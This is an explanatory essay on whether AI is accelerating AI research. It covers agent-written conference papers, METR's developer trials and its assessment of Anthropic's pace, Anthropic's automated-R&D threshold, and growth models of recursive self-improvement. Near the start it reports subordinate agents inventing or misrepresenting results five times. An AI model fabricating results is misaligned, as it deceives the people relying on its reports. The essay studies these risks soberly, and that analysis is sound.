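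Criticism didn't help much, although the AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent and exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

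There was little sign of cheating. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. The failures came mostly from poor judgment about what would count as a good answer.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A software fault also reset the data agent 14 times and the personas agent five times, so both lost some of their accumulated context. The team reran the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to see whether the set-up had caused the agent's mistakes. The new agent used up its credits in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and repeated most of the same mistakes, though it did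 find a suitable real-world dataset.

The result is somewhat dated, because both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had limited the research abilities of the stronger model the team wanted to test. Still, the agents had money and time left, so a larger budget would probably not have fixed the papers.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done much better when a program can score every attempt. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier tests, agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The agents could score each idea by how well the strong model performed after training, and they got better results than human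 researchers in a limited comparison.

Both experiments lasted long enough to involve more than a quick coding task, but Anthropic's agents were given a score to raise, while the agents in the NeurIPS test had to decide what would count as progress. This difference matters because an agent can see from a low score that an idea has failed, but after a hostile review it still has to work out whether the experiment, the data or the whole question is wrong.

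Much of AI development can be measured with a number, such as the loss after a training run or the speed of a piece of code. Agents have beaten an expert human baseline at reducing the training time of a small language model, the same kind of task as OpenAI's NanoGPT test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-specified measures. If it depends mostly on improving such measures, their two rejections matter much less.

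The gains from that kind of search may run out quickly, however. In *Does AI speed up research?*, futureecon estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour. Running the agent twice did not give two weeks' worth, because it had already found the improvements within its reach. This limit explains how an agent can beat a person at a fixed task and still not replace them. A better model would find more improvements, so the estimate may already be out of date.

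The term "open-ended" covers very different kinds of work. gentic.news reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged those sessions. Their own agents worked on a project lasting days and had to satisfy people who already knew the subject well.

### Why automation share isn't speed

If AI writes 80% of the code, people write only a fifth of it, but research would move five times as fast only if writing code were the whole job and each line were equally useful.

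As an invented example, suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Work that took 100 hours now takes 64, so the team is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the work would still take 60 hours, and the team would be about 1.7 times as fast. If checking the AI's code adds 10 hours to the 64, the speedup falls to about 1.35 times. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, with human code review now holding up the work.

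AI also leads teams to do work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a team that runs 100 trials a month might use AI to add 200 that it previously thought weren't worth the effort. If each added trial is a quarter as valuable as an old one, AI does two-thirds of the trials, but the team learns only 1.5 times as much as before. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company had also acquired much more compute, so agents don't account for all of the increase, and a count of experiments doesn't show how many were worth running.

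A low automation share can also be misleading. An AI that does large chunks of every task under close direction would rate 3 out of 5 on each, so it would "lead" none of them, yet it might save researchers hours a day. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, criticises the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

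OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for code and agent use. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, with compute as another constraint.

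## Measuring how much faster AI makes AI progress

Anthropic's staff estimated in October 2026 that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR concluded that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because they were estimating different things. The staff estimated labour uplift, which is how many times as productive AI makes researchers. METR estimated the pace of progress, which is how quickly models improve compared with some past period. A third measure, research speed, falls between the two and is how quickly a company finds better methods compared with its speed without AI.

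### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Waiting for chips limits how much faster coding can speed up research, and faster research doesn't add any training compute.

To see how much of the uplift disappears along the way, suppose that half of a company's progress comes from growing compute and half from better methods, and that AI speeds up only the methods:

pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × research speed

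Research would then have to run 2.4x as fast to raise the pace of progress to 1.7x. If research speed also grows with the square root of labour, because trials need chips as much as people, reaching this speed would take a labour uplift of about 5.8x (2.4²). The other rows in the table use the same two assumptions.

| Pace of progress | Research speed needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
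| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

The uplift needed to double the pace of progress depends more on the square-root assumption than on the even split between compute and methods. If compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 3x a year, methods supply 44% of progress and the uplift needed is about 11x. If methods improve 10x a year instead, they supply 62% and the uplift needed is about 7x. With an even split, the uplift needed is 9x if research speed grows with the square root of labour, 39x if it grows with labour to the power of 0.3, and about 5x if the power is 0.7. These figures are all calculated from the stated assumptions. Nobody has measured the exponent well at an AI company.

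Ajeya Cotra does a similar calculation for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She now works at METR, but she took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast, which in turn requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

Cotra then raises this to about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies normally make up for ideas getting harder to find by hiring more people and buying more chips. If a company finds ideas twice as fast, it also runs out of easy ones twice as fast, but its hiring continues much as before. AI therefore has to provide a growing uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain.

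A 10x uplift in her sense is also greater than the effect of a tenfold increase in staff, since people get in each other's way. It is as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains why even that might speed up the final result by much less than 10x. For example, the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

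### METR's trials with software developers

The best way to measure labour uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI and time their work. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects, most of which they had contributed to for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

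METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. That belief corresponds to a labour uplift of 1.25x (1/0.80), while the measured uplift was 0.84x (1/1.19).

That slowdown is out of date, because the models were much weaker than today's. The developers also knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between what they believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the later evidence is people reporting how much faster they feel.

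METR's follow-up in 2026 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the experiment difficult to run. Some refused to join a study that would forbid AI on half their tasks. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also became harder to measure how long tasks took, since a developer can do something else while several agents work. Because of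 these problems, METR decided to redesign the experiment.

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic could bar half its researchers from using Claude for six months and compare the results, but it would lose a great deal of work. Without such an experiment, METR had to estimate AI's effect from records and interviews.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published it on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, records of how much employees used AI, and forecasts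 of how a future model would perform.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance. Anthropic declined a few requests for information. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

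METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of the team accepted the central estimate, but some disagreed.

The main public evidence comes from scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

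Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of about 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. The Indian Express lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. For models that were never released to the public, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using them.

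Scores from internal models also help distinguish a lasting change in the rate of progress from a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one large step, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The later internal models score too high to fit that account easily.

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9x estimate is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed is a larger source of doubt. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

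### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, meaning 80% of the increase in pace rather than of all progress. If Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time one used to take, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the additional unit, or about 40% of the total. If the same share applies to the index, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7x, which would take a labour uplift of roughly 6x under the assumptions used earlier.

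METR first considered other explanations, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so its growth could explain the earlier slope but not the new one. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible causes of the initial rise, but argues that they can't explain why it has lasted.

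*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own record in its August risk report. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, and believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

The timing also fits. The slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, and AI has led a growing share of Anthropic's research since then. But the timing is limited evidence, because a fast-growing company changes many things at once.

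In its interviews, METR heard a plausible explanation of how AI could speed up research. One researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas they now give Claude many ideas and see which ones work. Staff also described "signs of life" of AI contributing autonomously to some parts of training, though not yet to the most important ones. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

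The 12x figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. It was the average answer for the most capable internal model in October, up from 6x for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If both answers were accurate, the square-root rule would turn 6x into a pace of about 1.7x and 12x into about 2.2x (arithmetic). Those results agree well with METR's estimate, and Cotra notes that 12x is close to her own figure of 10x.

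The polls are compatible with a doubling, but they don't provide a separate measurement of one. METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and their own productivity isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions, citing its own research on how poorly people judge such gains. Different exponents would also have turned the same 12x into a pace from 1.6x to 3.3x (powers of 0.3 and 0.7).

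### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk.

The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, forecasts for future models, most details of possible bottlenecks and much of METR's reasoning about the 80%. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

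Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

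His argument is reasonable for a training method that competitors could copy, but harder to accept for every aggregate figure, such as how much one stage of training has sped up. A government reviewer could read the details in confidence, and Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress obtain the full report. For now, outsiders can argue about the AECI slope because METR published it, but they mostly have to take the attribution to AI on trust. METR acknowledges that this makes the public rely on its judgement far more than it should.

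METR also reported finding no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### Objections to the estimate

Toby Ord offers the most specific alternative reading of the index. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports Ord's finding that the slope is only about 1.4 times the old one after allowing for this gain. Todd had suspected the same cause, but also considered chance and recovery from an earlier lag.

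Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted, and was never the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason not to treat 1.4x as the new best estimate, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because they can't see that evidence.

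METR also gets 1.4x, in a different way, when it includes models from every developer. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, in which case some of its speed-up would not carry over to the whole field, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Even so, the result is for Anthropic alone and doesn't establish that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has doubled its pace. The public ECI, which covers only released models, shows no such change.

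The choice of baseline period could affect the estimate just as much. METR acknowledges reasons to think that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal growth rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the 1.9x would fall to about 1.5x (1.9 ÷ 1.25).

AECI also consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on less well-defined work. Its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least certain, even though they affect the recent slope most.

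Other errors could make the measured acceleration too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which an average over the whole year would hide. It also thinks AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where METR found little acceleration in AI's test scores while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

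METR published its report five days before Anthropic set a price range for its shares, in an offering that Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) valued at up to $64.4 billion. A report that Claude was speeding up its own development could help sell those shares. Anthropic had invited METR in, controlled what it could publish and chose what to redact.

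KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

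METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating its speed for investors. A stronger objection is that a company can choose which true things to reveal. The share sale is a reason to want to see the redacted evidence, but it doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

The estimate was also higher than some people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the estimate doesn't just reflect what the team expected to find. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong and now expects superintelligence sooner than he did before.

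### Counting discoveries

Public records of discoveries can help show whether AI is speeding up progress, and no company can redact them. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public data on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Unlike benchmarks, these records cover problems that people already wanted to solve.

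Discovery counts can also mislead. Suppose researchers find twice as many software flaws after AI becomes available. The increase may come from better models, but it may also come from companies spending more on the search or people reporting small flaws they used to ignore. The easiest discoveries may also run out, so the count could fall even while the tools improve.

These records also measure what finished models can do, such as prove a theorem, whereas METR assessed how quickly Anthropic can make the next model. Records of new algorithms come closest to measuring that, because a better training method is itself a new algorithm, but AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret. The public series could stay flat while research inside the companies sped up, and it could rise sharply because more people gained access to an older model. Cunningham and Rush also published before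 Anthropic had finished training the last two internal models in METR's data.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of commitments on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Nobody claims that a model can do this yet, and Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to being able to.

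The threshold can also be met through a doubling of the pace of progress. Zinner sets out the conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with its fastest extended progress without such help.
- It is plausible that automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
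- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

The policy explicitly distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. By the conversion in the table, doubling their productivity would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's account of its position changed several times in 2026, sometimes within days:

| Date | Document | Position |
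|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had accelerated progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just under 2, though exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5x, with no finding of a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| November 2 | Amended share-sale filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
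| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | The company has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

The two August positions are closer than they sound. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the 2x threshold by July 15. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers could not tell from the public description, "less than a factor of 2", how close the estimate was.

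The November 9 and 10 documents are also consistent with each other, because the system card is about one model, while the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from later ones. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, which is useful because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

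So Anthropic has determined that it crossed its threshold, but it based this on a forecast of a doubling and did not claim that its current models had demonstrated one. Four days earlier, Cotra had made a stronger claim: on her reading of METR's report and the policy, the observed evidence already put the company over the threshold.

That stronger claim remains in dispute. If Ord's 1.4x is right, the observed pace falls well short of the threshold. Even METR's 1.9x is just under two, and its baseline is the average pace over 19 months. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI helped much, which would lower the ratio. The attribution condition is easier to meet, since even half of METR's 80% would count as a substantial part. The observed evidence therefore puts Anthropic near the threshold but doesn't settle whether it has crossed it. Outsiders can't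 see the forecasts that decided the matter for Anthropic, and the filing doesn't specify which future models it refers to or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy. Further reports are also promised in the November 10 filing. A useful analysis would separate the acceleration due to AI from the total acceleration, give the baseline for each, and include the forecasts behind the determination.

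According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic said on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either the original schedule or the delay. If Anthropic keeps to both measures, they will complicate the next estimate of its pace, because progress could slow in early 2027 even if AI is helping its researchers as much as ever.

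## Modelling whether self-improvement sustains itself

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, the company could stay at the new pace, speed up further, or slow down again as the easier ideas run out. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Most models of this adapt a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which steady technical progress requires ever more researchers.

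### The growth model

In the model, A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and E is research effort. Software efficiency grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, while a lower λ means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises to compensate.

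Growth in efficiency (A) stays steady only if effort (E) increases enough for E^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, r, is the returns to research.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the formula to a company where AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E (and ignoring a constant) gives:

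growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. One doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and the doubled workforce can support r more doublings. If r is below 1, each doubling leads to less than one further doubling, and progress slows.

The step from A to E is simplest when better software reduces the compute needed to run AI. When it makes training more efficient instead, the company gets a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this potentially questionable.

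### Two cases on either side of the threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last.

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on recent estimates of training efficiency. By our calculation, ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000x) would then take 2.8 years in the first case, 5.2 years in the second, and 3.75 years at a constant pace. Although r = 1 is a sharp threshold in the mathematics, paths on either side of it look similar for years, and they are even harder to tell apart because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ by a factor of five or more.

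Over a longer period the two cases diverge. With r at 1.2, the doubling times, in units of 4.5 months, form the series 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + ..., which adds up to about 15. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into about five and a half years. With r at 0.8, the series has no finite total, and A keeps growing but ever more slowly.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The formula can describe a period of growth well and then fail as progress approaches a limit, just as an exponential curve describes a population's early growth until food runs short. Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, so his r is 1.1 in the first case, but the threshold is still 1.

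One such limit is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In the formula, every improvement helps with research immediately, but in practice a developer has to build a better model before it can help. If each round has a minimum length, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

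Growth would reach infinity only if the rounds kept shrinking towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, with AI researchers running on computers that they made faster. If computing speed first doubled in two years, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

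Real training runs can take three months or more. With r at 1.2, a doubling would take two weeks once growth was ten times as fast as at the start. To keep that pace if each new model still took three months to train, each would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before (our calculation). Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

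Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle at a faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. Rising growth rates would therefore not be evidence that growth was heading for infinity.

### Estimating r from past progress

When growth is steady, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency tripled each year and that research effort, counting both staff and chips for experiments, roughly tripled too. That gives r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold.

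Small changes in either figure move r across the threshold. In the table, we apply the same division to the efficiency estimates from earlier sections. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2x to 3x a year.

| Estimate of yearly efficiency gain | r if effort grows 2x a year | r if effort grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x (Patel and Han) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
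| 3x (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r more carefully for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

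Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value could be lower. The data come from years when training compute grew rapidly, and some gains, such as those from the transformer, depend on scale. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from growth in compute, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without.

Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out gains made after pretraining, and counting researchers ignores the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could. There is also little reason to trust the formula for extremely fast growth, because economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year.

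Some of the dispute is about β alone. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas get harder to find in both worked cases above, where β is 0.5, and growth still speeds up in one of them.

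### While people still do part of the research

Today AI does only some of the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. If each doubling of efficiency raises effort by s doublings, where s is less than 1, the growth rate becomes A^(sλ − β), and growth speeds up only if r × s is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, s must exceed 0.83. The product r × s, which can be called the strength of the loop, rises as AI takes over more of the work.

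*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates this strength from Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores. The paper, led by Tom Cunningham, asks whether acceleration is "self-sustaining", meaning that AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or chips. It uses this term instead of "recursive self-improvement" because the latter has so many meanings (METR, 2026).

Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score (6.5 × ln 2). With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

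The paper then roughly estimates the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5).

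The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the same evidence shows that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

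The paper also offers a second way to estimate the gain, without using staff surveys. Older data suggest that one extra ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. By our calculation, that share would have to be between 50% and 100% for the effect to reach 15%.

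Companies don't publish the share of their research compute that goes to running coding models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that this part of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could still be a small part of the total. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, one improvement leads to another 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the first. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, methods would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback (our calculation).

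It is hard to tell from the pace of progress alone whether a self-improvement loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research in a single "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev shows that a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

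### Several loops at once

Hardware adds feedback loops to the one in software research. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can help design the chips. Tom Davidson and three economists worked out how such loops combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their matrix records how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, growth accelerates on its own if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

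The calculation is simple with only two loops. In an invented example, one loop improves training methods and has a strength of 0.8, and the other improves methods for running models and has a strength of 0.7. These strengths fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.3. Together the loops sustain themselves if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of these gaps, which is 0.06. If a 1% gain in either kind of method speeds up work on the other by 0.3%, the product of the effects is 0.09 and growth accelerates, though neither loop could do this alone. If the effect is only 0.2%, the product is 0.04 and growth doesn't accelerate.

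Chan and colleagues also report a finding from Davidson's paper that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. However, any loop that includes chips is slow because they take years to design and manufacture.

Some evidence suggests that making AI cheaper does little to improve training methods. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model as it spent more on running the agents. Their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding improvements. If that is typical, running many more copies of the same AI adds little.

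Loops can also weaken after a strong start, because Amdahl's law applies to training as well as to research. If AI can improve only one of two steps that each use half the compute, training can at most become twice as efficient. Some gains are also limited. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress.

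### Naam's estimate, and what the November evidence changes

In September 2026, Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. His evidence includes the short time horizons he finds in OpenAI's data on its own research, and an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

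According to Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, he also argued that research has diminishing returns, that each advance needs far more money and compute, and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

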